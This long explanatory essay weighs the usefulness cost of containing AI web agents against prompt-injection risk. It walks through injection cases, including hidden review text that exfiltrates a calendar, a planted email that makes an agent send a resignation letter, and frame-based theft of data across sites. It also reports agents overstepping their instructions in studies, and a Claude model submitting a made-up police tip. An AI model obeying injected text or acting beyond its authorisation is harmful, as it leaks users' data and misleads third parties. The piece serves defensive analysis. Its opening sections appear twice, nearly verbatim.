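# The usefulness cost of containing web agents and how deployers trade it off

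## What web agents do and how the cost of containing them is measured

A web agent is an AI system that completes tasks for a user by reading web pages and acting on them, by clicking, typing or submitting forms. A language model receives the text or an image of a page, picks an action, receives the resulting page, and repeats these steps until it marks the task as finished. In October 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with such an agent. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), quotes an example task from the help page: research a meal plan, list the ingredients, and fill a grocery cart ready for delivery.

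When Atlas launched, its agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or use saved passwords. Users could also choose a logged-out mode, in which the agent ran without the browser's existing cookies, the small files websites use to recognise account holders. These limits are containment because software outside the model enforces them, whatever the model tries to do. OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT to ask before taking many important actions, but this training is not containment because it makes the behaviour likely without guaranteeing it.

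An agent's deployer is whoever decides how it runs. This may be the individual user, an organisation's administrator, or the company that ships the product and sets its defaults. Nearly every limit a deployer adds prevents some harm and also some useful work, so the deployer has to judge whether preventing the harm is worth losing the work.

### One task, followed through

Suppose a user asks for a Thai restaurant near the office, a table for six on Thursday evening, and an entry in the calendar.

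| Step | Content that strangers can write | User's data and accounts | What leaves or changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check which hours are free | Invitations from outsiders | Calendar | Little |
| Search and compare restaurants | Restaurant pages, reviews, adverts | Whatever the agent already holds | The address of every page it opens |
| Book the table | Reviews and adverts on the booking site | Account, phone number, card | A submitted form, perhaps a deposit |
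| Add the event | Text copied from the booking page | Calendar, colleagues' addresses | A new event and six invitations |

Even if the booking site belongs to a reputable company, its pages carry text from anyone who leaves a review. Reading a page also sends data, though less visibly. The browser transmits the page's address to open it, and whoever writes that address can add text to it. So an agent that only looks things up can still pass information to the owner of a server.

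### Prompt injection, and agents that overstep without an attacker

Suppose one of the reviews contains a line of white text on a white background. It tells AI assistants that the restaurant has moved its bookings to a new site, which needs the diner's calendar for the week to confirm a table. If the agent treats this line as an instruction, it can paste the calendar, which it already has access to, into a form. This is prompt injection, an attack in which an agent treats text on a page or in a file as an instruction.

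Willison, who coined the term, explains the weakness in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). The model receives the user's request and the page's content as a single sequence of tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), and it cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from. Telling it to ignore every instruction on a page would break ordinary browsing. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDyn*, a benchmark for agents that use shopping, email, banking and similar tools, that most instructions in outside content are harmless and many are necessary, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. An instruction may be trustworthy in a site's own interface but not in a customer review.

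The other main source of harm is the agent's own behaviour, without any attacker involved. An agent can do something the user never asked for, whether or not it finishes the job. This happens partly because users rarely list what is off-limits, so the agent has to infer the scope of its task (*Overeager Coding Agents*, 2026). OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) also warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there.

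Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tried to measure how often this happens. They collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions and built 286 tasks from them, each with a list of actions that would go beyond what the user had asked. In one task, the user wants a compilation error diagnosed and allows the agent to consult a forum, but the agent posts a reply containing sensitive code from the user's account. The researchers ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of all runs and in 19.1% of the runs where they completed the task, so completing a task was no evidence that the agent had stayed within its instructions. More reasoning effort made no overall difference to how often agents overstepped.

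These agents used tools rather than driving a browser, and the test environment left the forbidden actions open to them by design. The figure therefore describes uncontained agents on tasks built around known temptations, rather than everyday use. *SNARE* (2026) reports almost the same figure for coding agents, 19.51% of benign tasks, but its scenarios were also designed to elicit the behaviour, so I would read little into the agreement.

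## What web agents do and how the cost of containing them is measured

A web agent is an AI system that completes tasks for a user by reading web pages and acting on them, by clicking, typing or submitting forms. A language model receives the text or an image of a page, picks an action, receives the resulting page, and repeats this until it judges the task finished. In October 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with such an agent. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), quotes the help page's example of a task, which is to research a meal plan, list the ingredients, and fill a grocery cart ready for delivery.

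At launch, the Atlas agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or use saved passwords. Users could also choose a logged-out mode, in which the agent had no access to the browser's existing cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise account holders. These limits are containment because software outside the model enforces them, regardless of what the model outputs. OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT to ask the user before taking many important actions, but this is not containment because training makes a behaviour likely without guaranteeing it.

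An agent's deployer is whoever decides how it runs. This may be the individual user, an organisation's administrator, or the company that ships the product and sets its defaults. Most limits a deployer adds prevent some useful work as well as some harm, and the deployer has to judge whether preventing the harm is worth losing the work.

### One task, followed through

Suppose a user asks for a Thai restaurant near the office, a table for six on Thursday evening, and an entry in the calendar.

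| Step | Content that strangers can write | User's data and accounts | What leaves or changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check which hours are free | Invitations from outsiders | Calendar | Little |
| Search and compare restaurants | Restaurant pages, reviews, adverts | Whatever the agent already holds | The address of every page it opens |
| Book the table | Reviews and adverts on the booking site | Account, phone number, card | A form, perhaps a deposit |
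| Add the event | Text from the booking page | Calendar, colleagues' addresses | A new event and invitations |

The booking site may belong to a reputable company, but its pages still carry text from anyone who leaves a review. Reading a page also sends data, though less visibly, because the browser transmits the page's address and whoever writes that address can add text to it. An agent that only looks things up can therefore still pass information to the owner of a server.

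### Prompt injection, and agents that overstep without an attacker

Suppose one of the reviews contains a line of white text on a white background. It tells AI assistants that the restaurant has moved its bookings to a new site, which needs the diner's calendar for the week to confirm a table. An agent that obeys the line already has access to the calendar and can paste it into a form on the new site. This is prompt injection, an attack in which the agent treats text on a page or in a file as an instruction.

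Willison, who coined the term, explains the weakness in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). The user's request and the page's content reach the model as a single sequence of tokens (the fragments of text it processes), and the model cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from. Telling it to ignore every instruction on a page would break ordinary browsing. In *AgentDyn*, a benchmark for agents that use shopping, email, banking and similar tools, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out that most instructions in outside content are harmless and help with the task, such as a checkout page's request that the customer log in first. An instruction that deserves trust in a site's own interface may not deserve it in a customer review.

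The other main source of harm is that an agent can finish the job but also do something the user never asked for, even without an attacker. This happens partly because users rarely list what is off-limits, so the agent has to infer the scope of its task, according to *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026). OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that even a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised there.

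Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tried to measure how often agents overstep. They collected 44 documented cases and built 286 tasks from them, each with a list of actions that would exceed the user's request. In one, the user asks the agent to diagnose a compilation error and lets it consult a forum, and the agent posts a reply containing sensitive code from the user's account. The researchers tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of all runs and in 19.1% of the runs where they completed the task, so completing a task did not indicate that an agent had stayed within the request. More reasoning effort made no overall difference to how often agents overstepped.

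These agents used tools but did not drive a browser, and the test environment deliberately left the forbidden actions open to them. The figure describes uncontained agents on tasks built around known temptations, and the rate in everyday use may be quite different. *SNARE* (2026) reports almost the same figure for coding agents, 19.51% of benign tasks, but its scenarios also aim to elicit the behaviour, so the agreement is weak evidence of how often it occurs in everyday use.

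Zhang and colleagues compared 87 matched pairs of tasks and found, more surprisingly, that agents overstepped more often under pressure from ordinary circumstances (23.5% of runs) than from a malicious injection (17.6%). The injections were fixed texts that nobody refined against the agent, so attackers may well be the larger danger in practice. Still, a deployer who plans only for attackers will miss the overstepping that ordinary circumstances cause.

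Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes another case, this one from the live web. In July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page concerned an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and had a police tip form, and the model submitted a made-up tip. Anthropic had told it never to log in, enter personal data or make purchases, but the company said "the instructions did not rule out form submissions", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026) reports that Anthropic's agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department. The company's own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal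 use* (2026), describes the real-world impact of the cases it found as minimal. Anthropic still contained its agents by switching off live internet access for all internal evaluations.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can place instructions in the untrusted content that tell the agent to send out the private data, so removing any one of the three stops the theft. Outbound channels are easy to overlook because, by Willison's count, they include loading an image or offering the user a link to click. He lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated the attack by mid-2025, and observes that vendors usually fixed them by closing the outbound channel.

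Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Within one session an agent should have no more than two of three properties:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run autonomously; its actions need a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta adapted the name from a browser rule that Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, traces to 2019. That rule lets code combine at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Property [C] is broader than the trifecta's outbound channel because it also covers actions such as deleting files or spending money, which can do harm without leaking anything.

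The dinner booking needs all three properties, and Meta's worked examples indicate how removing or restricting each one would limit the agent. Meta's research assistant lacks [B]. It browses freely and fills in forms, but in a sandbox (a restricted environment) without the user's session data, so it could find the restaurant but could not check whether the user was free on Thursday. Meta's internal coding agent lacks [A]. It reads only material that a filter has traced to trusted authors, which would rule out the restaurant reviews and, strictly speaking, the booking site. Meta's travel assistant has [C] only in restricted form. It searches the web and knows the user's details, but the user must confirm every reservation or payment, and the agent is not allowed to open web addresses that it composed itself. It could book the table, but would have to interrupt the user for confirmation.

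Splitting the task recovers some of the loss. Meta allows an agent to browse first, then irreversibly lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The dinner agent could choose a restaurant this way and then add the event to the calendar, but it could not send the invitations.

Meta's first diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison (2025) objected in *New prompt injection papers* that untrusted input combined with the power to change things can do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers every sensitive system, so an agent without it can write only to systems that do not matter for its user's security. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's argument works for the user's own systems, but an agent with no account and no private data can still harm others, for example by sending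 a false tip to the police. Meta says that the rule does not cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, so it does not address much of the overstepping.

### What containment costs

Containment makes some tasks impossible. An agent in a logged-out session cannot read the user's calendar, however capable the model. Other tasks succeed less often because a safeguard blocks a page the agent needed or misclassifies a helpful instruction as an attack. Containment also takes time to set up, slows runs, and interrupts people with permission requests, which they may learn to grant without reading.

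Researchers call the share of legitimate tasks that an agent completes its utility, and they measure how much containment lowers it. Much later work builds on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark for tool-using agents. It measures benign utility with no attack present, and utility under attack, which counts only the user tasks that the agent completes without any side effects from the attack. The benchmark's attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

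Reporting only benign utility can hide how much a safeguard reduces an agent's usefulness under attack. Li and colleagues tested PromptGuard2, a filter that checks the results of an agent's tool calls for injections, on agents running GPT-4o, now an old model. With the filter, benign utility rose from 53% to 60%, but utility under attack fell from 56% to 21% because the filter discarded any suspicious-looking result in full, including information the task needed. The attack success rate fell only from 38% to 27%.

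A utility figure also depends on which tasks the researchers chose. Logging the agent out barely lowers utility on a benchmark of open research questions, but removes almost all of it on one about managing an inbox. Small samples make the figure noisier. WASP, a test of web agents on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, has 37 benign tasks, according to *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), so a drop of ten percentage points is about four tasks.

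These measurements mostly leave out the burden of interrupting the user. Li and colleagues found that their agents' repeated requests for user confirmation lowered utility, so they instructed the agents to finish every task without asking. That is reasonable in a benchmark with no user, but the resulting scores don't reflect interruptions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) does better by reporting the load on human approvers alongside task completion and attack success. Interruptions may reduce overstepping. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs where they consulted the user before completing the task and in 21.6% of the rest. This is a correlation, and the user was a simulation that answered every question and never lost patience.

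### When containment pays

With these quantities a deployer can compare the two ways of running an agent. Let v be the value of a completed task and u the utility, so that v × u is what an average task brings in. Let q be the chance that a task meets an attack, s the attack success rate, and L the loss from a successful attack, so that q × s × L is the expected loss per task. Let f be the added friction per task, in money. Write 0 for the uncontained agent and 1 for the contained one. An average task is then worth vu₀ − qs₀L without containment and vu₁ − qs₁L − f with it. The second amount is larger when

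q(s₀ − s₁)L > v(u₀ − u₁) + f.

On the left is the loss that containment prevents, and on the right the work and time that it costs.

Suppose a completed task is worth $10, containment lowers utility from 80% to 70%, and friction is zero. Containment then costs $1 per task. If one task in 10,000 encounters an attack, and containment cuts the attack success rate from 50% to 5%, it prevents 0.0001 × 0.45 = 0.000045 successful attacks per task. It therefore pays for itself only if a successful attack costs more than $1 ÷ 0.000045, or about $22,000. Someone who runs twenty tasks a week would lose roughly $1,000 a year in unfinished work to lower the yearly risk of a successful attack from about 5% to about 0.5%. That is a poor bargain for an account that can only order groceries, but probably a good one for a company mailbox.

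The threshold moves a long way when the assumptions do:

| Change to the invented example | Containment pays if a successful attack costs more than about |
|---|---|
| None | $22,000 |
| One task in 1,000 meets an attack | $2,200 |
| Utility falls by one point instead of ten | $2,200 |
| Friction costs $1 per task | $44,000 |
| Attack success falls from 5% to 0.5% | $220,000 |
| The task becomes impossible, and so does the attack | $160,000 |

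If models come to resist most attacks unaided, the case for containment weakens, because it prevents fewer successful attacks but reduces usefulness by the same amount. The number a deployer is least likely to know is q. Benchmarks like AgentDojo can't be used to estimate it, because researchers plant an attack in every security test case. A tenfold error in q shifts the threshold by a factor of ten.

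The rule counts only attacks. Containment can also reduce overstepping, and a deployer could include that benefit by multiplying the fall in the rate of oversteps by their average cost and adding the result to the left-hand side. Even a small average cost might matter if oversteps are much more common than attacks.

The rule is also less reliable when a few attacks are catastrophic, because L is an average. Suppose 999 of 1,000 successful attacks cost $500 each and the other costs $30 million. The average is about $30,500, so containment pays. But a deployer who looks back over a hundred successful attacks has a 90% chance of having seen only $500 losses, and would conclude that containment doesn't pay. A firm that could not survive a $30 million loss should not base its decision on the average.

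The size of L depends on whose losses the deployer counts. If it counts only its own, it leaves out those of the police force that reads a false tip and the colleague whose address leaks along with the calendar. Including them raises L and favours containment, but the deployer has little reason to do so unless the law, a contract or bad publicity makes it bear those losses.

Finally, the rule treats q and s as constants, but attackers respond to what deployers do. Agents that hold more valuable accounts attract more attacks, which raises q. s is often measured with fixed attack texts, and *ceLLMate* (2025) criticises WASP because its static attacks seldom achieve their goal and so barely test a defence. Willison reports that Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out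 of its safety rules), with success rates above 90% for most of them. The rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero.

Attackers can greatly improve their chances just by retrying, so *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) also reports Success@N, the share of test cases in which at least one of N attempts succeeds. If attempts were independent, a 5% success rate would become 64% over twenty tries and 92% over fifty, which would erase most of containment's advantage in the invented example. The defences that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke try to recognise an attack or train the model to resist it, and an attacker can keep rewording until one version gets through. However, repeated attempts cannot steal credentials from a session that holds none.

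## Running the agent logged out

The simplest way to keep credentials away from a web agent is to run it in a browser that is not signed in to anything. The agent then sees only what each website shows to logged-out visitors. How much less useful this makes the agent depends on how much of the work people delegate requires a login.

### What an agent inherits from the user's browser

A website's server handles each request for a page separately, and nothing in the request itself shows that it comes from the same person as the last one. Cookies solve this. When a user signs in, four things happen:

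1. The browser sends the username and password, and perhaps a one-time code, to the server.
2. The server checks them, opens a session for the account, and returns a long random identifier in a cookie.
3. The browser stores the cookie and attaches it to every later request to that site.
4. The server looks up the identifier and treats each request as the account holder's until the session ends.

Notebookcheck, a technology site, points out that once a user has logged in, the session cookie is enough to enter the account without the password or the second factor.

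An agent that runs in the user's own browser sends its requests with these cookies attached, so it can use every account the user is signed in to, including those unrelated to the task. An agent looking for a Thai restaurant could also open the user's mailbox. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas release notes* list a feature for importing cookies from Chrome, so Atlas users could bring their existing sessions with them. Zenity Labs' *Exploring the Risks of ChatGPT's Atlas Browser* explains that an attacker who hijacks the agent can do whatever the user can do, such as sending emails or copying files out of Google Drive.

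OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) demonstrates an attack found by a model that OpenAI had trained to search for attacks on its own agent. The attack began with an email, planted in the user's inbox, that told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf. A logged-out agent would have been stopped at the mail provider's login page, so it could not have sent the resignation letter or set up the out-of-office reply.

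### Atlas's logged-out mode

Logged-out mode controlled only the account access the agent started with. According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, the user could still approve a login during a task.

Logged-out mode also left the agent with some personal data. The agent still had the user's request, including any address or phone number in it, and could still open a malicious page or submit a public form. Atlas could also draw on ChatGPT's stored memories of the user, and Zenity Labs showed that a memory planted in an ordinary ChatGPT conversation carried over into Atlas. OpenAI defined logged-out mode by cookies and accounts and did not mention memories, so a cautious user would have turned memories off as well.

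Atlas's other limits applied whether or not the agent was logged in, and each made it less useful. Without downloads, the agent could not save a bank statement. Without access to the computer's files, it could not attach a CV to a job application. Axios' *OpenAI's new browser sparks privacy, security concerns* (2025) reports that it also could not use autofill data, so the user had to supply details the browser already held.

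On sensitive sites such as banks, the agent was supposed to pause unless the user kept the tab open and watched. This "Watch Mode" lets the agent do the task but removes much of the reason to delegate it. It also depends on recognising which sites are sensitive, whereas withholding cookies does not. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, tried only two sites, GitHub and an online bank, and on both the agent carried on after he had switched to another application.

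### How much of the work needs a login

For Consumer Reports' *Should You Use an AI Browser Like ChatGPT Atlas?*, a reporter gave Atlas, Comet and Microsoft's Edge three tasks. Atlas filled in a restaurant booking on OpenTable up to the final confirmation in about 90 seconds, asking only for contact details, and compared two laptops in about two minutes. Neither task required an account. Atlas could not start the third task, summarising the last five emails in a Gmail inbox, until the reporter signed in.

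The best evidence on what people delegate to agents comes from Comet, a browser with a built-in agent made by the AI search company Perplexity. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) studied desktop users between 9 July and 22 October 2025. Five of the six authors worked at Perplexity. The researchers used an automated classifier to categorize all agent queries from a random sample of 100,000 people who had used the agent. Agent queries were those in which the agent controlled the browser or acted on an external application such as a calendar. The sample excludes enterprise and government customers, people who had opted out of data retention, and queries in incognito mode. On a test set of 1,000 queries, the classifier matched the reference labels for broad topics 89% of the time and for specific tasks 81% of the time.

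Productivity accounted for 36% of the queries, learning and research for 21%, media for 16%, shopping for 10%, careers for 7% and travel for 7%. The table gives the shares of some narrower categories. The study did not record whether a task needed a login, so the table's middle column is a judgement based on how such sites usually work.

| Kind of task | What a logged-out agent can do | Share of agent queries |
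|---|---|---|
| Research | Most of it, on public pages | 7.9% |
| Shopping for goods | Search and compare, and sometimes fill a cart | 8.9% |
| Flights, lodging, trips and restaurants | Search, and book where the site accepts guests | 6.6% |
| Social media and messaging | Read some public posts | 6.7% |
| Courses | Little, since exercises usually require enrolment | 12.9% |
| Documents and spreadsheets | Little, except in files open to anyone with the link | 11.8% |
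| Account management | Almost nothing | 7.4% |
| Email | Nothing | 5.7% |
| Professional networking | Almost nothing | 3.6% |
| Calendar | Almost nothing | 0.9% |

The last five rows add up to 29% of queries. Courses and social media would bring the total to 49%.

The most-used websites suggest a similar range. Google's document services (12.0% of queries), email services (11.2%), LinkedIn (9.4%) and messaging services (2.5%) are of little use without an account, and together they hosted 35% of queries. Adding the social networks, course platforms and online editors on the study's list of top sites gives 49% again. YouTube (7.0%), Amazon (3.5%) and Google Maps (2.2%) are the main sites on the list that work reasonably well without an account. Email services hosted about twice as many queries as the email category contains, presumably because people also use their mailboxes for other kinds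 of work.

So probably three to five of every ten queries depended on a login, but this is a rough inference because task shares do not directly measure how many tasks need one. Someone who asks about a product on Amazon may want its price, which needs no login, or the date of their last order, which does, and both queries could fall under shopping. The agent could also reach some applications through direct connections, which would still work without browser cookies.

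The sample may also be unrepresentative. Leaving out enterprise customers probably lowers the share of work behind a login, but the study overlapped with the start of the university year and a campus promotion, which may have inflated the share for courses. Perplexity advertised Comet for inboxes, groceries and finances, according to the AI Agent Index's *Comet*, so users may have learned to use it for those tasks. Each query also counts once, regardless of how much time it saves.

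A logged-out agent remains useful for shopping and travel because people mostly delegate the early steps. Yang and colleagues found that 72% of queries about goods involved searching and 20% involved adding something to a cart, while purchases fell below the 5% cut-off for their list. Among flight queries, 93% involved a search and 9.5% a booking. Bookings were more common in restaurant queries, at 25%. Users willing to complete the purchase or booking themselves can therefore keep most of the agent's usefulness for these tasks without giving it access to an account. Email tasks cannot be divided this way, because even searching the inbox requires a login.

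A benchmark that uses only public pages would not show how much usefulness an agent loses by running logged out. I know of no count of login tasks across the common web-agent benchmarks, so a logged-out agent's good score is weak evidence of everyday usefulness unless the benchmark's makers state how many tasks need an account.

An average over all tasks also overstates the loss of usefulness for a deployer who can choose the mode for each task. Logged-out mode barely limits the agent in public research, so even a small risk justifies it. It makes the agent useless for email, so only the threat of a very large loss would justify it there.

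### What replaced Atlas

OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026 and moved its agent into other products, according to OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. ChatGPT Work, a paid service for longer tasks, has a "cloud browser" that runs on a remote computer. The ChatGPT desktop app has a built-in browser, and a Chrome extension lets the agent work in the user's existing browser.

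The cloud browser began with a stricter version of logged-out mode. An early edition of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* stated that the browser worked only on public pages. It did not accept credentials, use a password manager or complete payments, and tasks that needed any of these stopped. OpenAI's example tasks included checking restaurant availability, finding an item in a nearby shop, looking for flights, and asking businesses for quotes through public forms.

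OpenAI relaxed this restriction on 25 August 2026 by letting Plus and Pro subscribers sign in to some websites. The new examples in OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* include signing up for a utility plan, booking an appointment at a motor vehicle office, and checking the price of an X-ray in an insurer's portal. Comparing these with the earlier examples gives a fair picture of what OpenAI thought the restriction had ruled out. The notes include no figures for how many tasks had stopped at a login page, or for attacks before and after the change.

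Even the early cloud browser was not fully isolated from the user's data, because it could combine public websites with their connected apps. For example, it could take a parcel's details from an email account and look them up on a tracking page. An agent that does this reads private mail, processes text written by strangers and can send data out through a web form, so it has all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta even when its browser is not signed in to any site.

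### Between logged in and logged out

In ChatGPT's cloud browser, users can sign the agent in to one site at a time. According to the current edition of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT pauses at a login page and shows the user a sign-in form. A separate model first checks the request for signs of phishing. The username and password go straight to the remote browser. The agent's model can't see them, but it then continues in the signed-in session.

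Logging the agent in to only one site recovers the tasks inside that account and keeps the user's other accounts out of reach, but it does little to protect the account itself. The resignation attack needed only the mailbox, which holds private data, accepts text from anyone, and can send messages. One-site access is a better tradeoff for a utility account, where strangers can write very little.

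The benefit also shrinks over time, because each session stays open for future tasks until it expires. A user who signs in to an insurer one week and a mailbox the next ends up with a cloud browser logged in to both, much like the one at home. The user can undo this by clearing a site's cookies in the settings, but has to remember to do so. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* also reports that some websites' security measures blocked the login.

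A user can take over at the login page, sign in, and hand the browser back. This protects the password, but the agent still gets the same session as if it had inherited the user's cookie. Alternatively, the agent can prepare everything while logged out, and the user can finish the job in their own browser. The agent then never holds a logged-in session, so an attacker has no account to misuse. This suits the many shopping and travel tasks that end with a choice. However, shops often tie a cart to the session that filled it, so the user may have to fill it again.

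In November 2026, OpenAI began offering ChatGPT Wallet to adult Pro subscribers in the United States, according to *Mga note ng pag-release*, a Filipino edition of its release notes. The user reviews the merchant, items and total, then approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. The agent pays with a substitute credential that hides the real card number. This lets a logged-out agent buy from shops that accept both guests and agents. The remaining risk is that the user approves a bad purchase.

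**Narrow access tokens.** An agent can also reach an account without a browser. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) lists the ways ChatGPT could open a user's Google Drive: through a dedicated tool, through a browser with the user's login, or through code with an access token. A session cookie usually gives the agent nearly all of the account holder's powers, whereas a token can limit it to a short list of operations, such as reading calendar events but not creating them. The server refuses everything else, regardless of what the model attempts.

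Tokens can also be quicker. In the Consumer Reports test, Comet connected to Gmail with a token and summarised the five emails in about 40 seconds, while Atlas took two and a half minutes to click through them. But the token gave Comet ongoing access to the mailbox. A read-only token would have prevented the resignation letter, though an agent that can read mail and open web pages can still leak what it reads. Tokens work only where a service offers them, and their permissions are often broader than the task requires.

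Instead of lending the agent their own account, users can give it a separate one and share only selected things with it. If the dinner agent's account could see only when its user was busy, the agent could check Thursday evening without reading any meeting titles. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* describe a related arrangement for companies, in which a team shares one connection to a tool and the connected account determines what each task can read and do. An administrator can limit every task on the team by connecting an account with access to one folder, whereas connecting a personal account extends that account's reach to everybody who can edit the team's tasks.

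With a separate account, the agent can again do much of the work on shared documents and calendars, but someone has to set up and maintain the sharing. Separate accounts don't help with tasks tied to the user's identity, such as renewing a passport. It is unclear how many tasks either tokens or separate accounts make possible again in practice, since neither Stein nor OpenAI reports a measurement.

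### Which mode people end up using

OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, recommended logged-out mode for any Atlas task that did not require acting in the user's accounts. He considered logged-in mode suitable for well-defined actions on very trusted sites, such as adding ingredients to a shopping cart, and warned against requests like "review my emails and take whatever actions are needed". The advice is sensible, but to follow it users must make a security judgement before every task. Willison, who runs his own coding agents in browsers without his logins, called that an unfair burden on almost any user.

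Atlas users could easily skip this judgement because, as Zenity Labs observed, the mode they chose first became the default whenever they turned the agent on again. Someone who first used the agent for email would therefore give it access to their mailbox during a later restaurant search, unless they switched modes. The default could also have kept people logged out, but only until they had a task that needed an account.

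It is unknown how often people chose logged-out mode. Neither OpenAI's guidance on Atlas nor Zenity's analysis gives a figure, and the Comet study by Yang and colleagues can't provide one. That study excluded "logged-out users", but these appear to be people who were not signed in to Perplexity itself.

The newer products, the cloud browser and the desktop app's built-in browser, are safer by default because they start without the user's existing sessions, so an account becomes available only after a deliberate sign-in. But when a task in the built-in browser needs an account, ChatGPT may suggest switching to Chrome, where the extension can use a session that is already open, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. Switching saves the user a login but gives the agent access to their existing Chrome profile, including cookies.

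## Keeping websites separate from one another

An agent that works in the user's own browser can reach every account open there. Browsers have kept sites apart since 1995, so a hostile website cannot reach those accounts itself, but it can try to make the agent fetch data from them. Keeping sites apart for the agent as well would stop it from doing so. However, many of the tasks people give to agents consist of moving information from one site to another.

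### How an agent carries data between sites

Browsers separate websites by the same-origin policy. Two pages have the same origin only if their protocol, host name and port all match, so www.example.com and example.com are separate. If a user has a bank's page and a hostile page open in two tabs, code on the hostile page cannot read the balance, press the transfer button or copy the bank's cookies, even if the hostile page displays the bank's page inside itself in a frame. The policy restricts only the code on web pages, so the user can still copy the balance from one tab and paste it into the other.

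An agent can do the same copying and pasting, and an attacker can exploit this in four steps:

1. The user asks the agent about an email, and the text of the email enters the model's context, the record of what it has read so far.
2. The user then asks the agent to fill in a form on a hostile page. The code on that page still cannot read the email.
3. The page's text contains an instruction to put the email into the form, and this text enters the same context.
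4. If the model follows the instruction, the agent types the email into the form. The browser treats this like typing by the user and blocks nothing.

In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, the security firm Trail of Bits describes carrying out attacks of this kind on several agentic browsers, which have a built-in agent. It does not name the browsers because their vendors declined coordinated disclosure. In one attack, a page told the agent to read the user's name from a site where the user was signed in, then open a non-existent Wikipedia subdomain containing that name. Just looking up the address sends the name over the network, where an eavesdropper may be able to read it.

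### Seven browsers compared

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested how seven agentic browsers handled the boundary between sites in late January and early February 2026. They built a page that said Alice likes cats and contained a frame from another domain that said she likes horses, then asked each agent which animals Alice likes. An agent that mentioned horses had read the frame from the other domain. They also tested whether the agent could read other tabs and type into a page.

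| Browser | Reads frames from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Types into pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

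To steal content from another site, an attacker needs an agent that can read that content, can send it somewhere, and follows the attacker's instructions. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that the agent in Atlas met all three conditions. Their page displayed another site in a frame and asked the agent to include the frame's content in its summary, then type that summary into a form that submitted itself. A hostile frame could also steal content from the page around it. This second attack is more worrying because ordinary pages contain many frames that carry adverts, whereas sensitive sites usually block other sites from displaying them in frames.

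Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet could also read and send the data, but they did not follow the researchers' simple injection. Their protection therefore depended on their models continuing to ignore such instructions. Claude for Chrome could do the most damage if an injection succeeded, because it could run its own code inside any page. The researchers had turned on its "Act without asking" setting, though, so a user who left approvals on would have had another chance to stop an attack.

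The more restrictive browsers were safer because their agents could do less. When the user pressed a button for a summary, Firefox sent the model the page's text without the contents of any frames, even those from the same site. Such an agent cannot leak a bank balance into a form, but it also cannot book a restaurant or see a booking calendar that the restaurant has embedded from another company. Edge's agent could read every open tab but could not type, so it could compare products but not order one. The study did not count completed tasks, so the loss of usefulness is inferred from these missing abilities.

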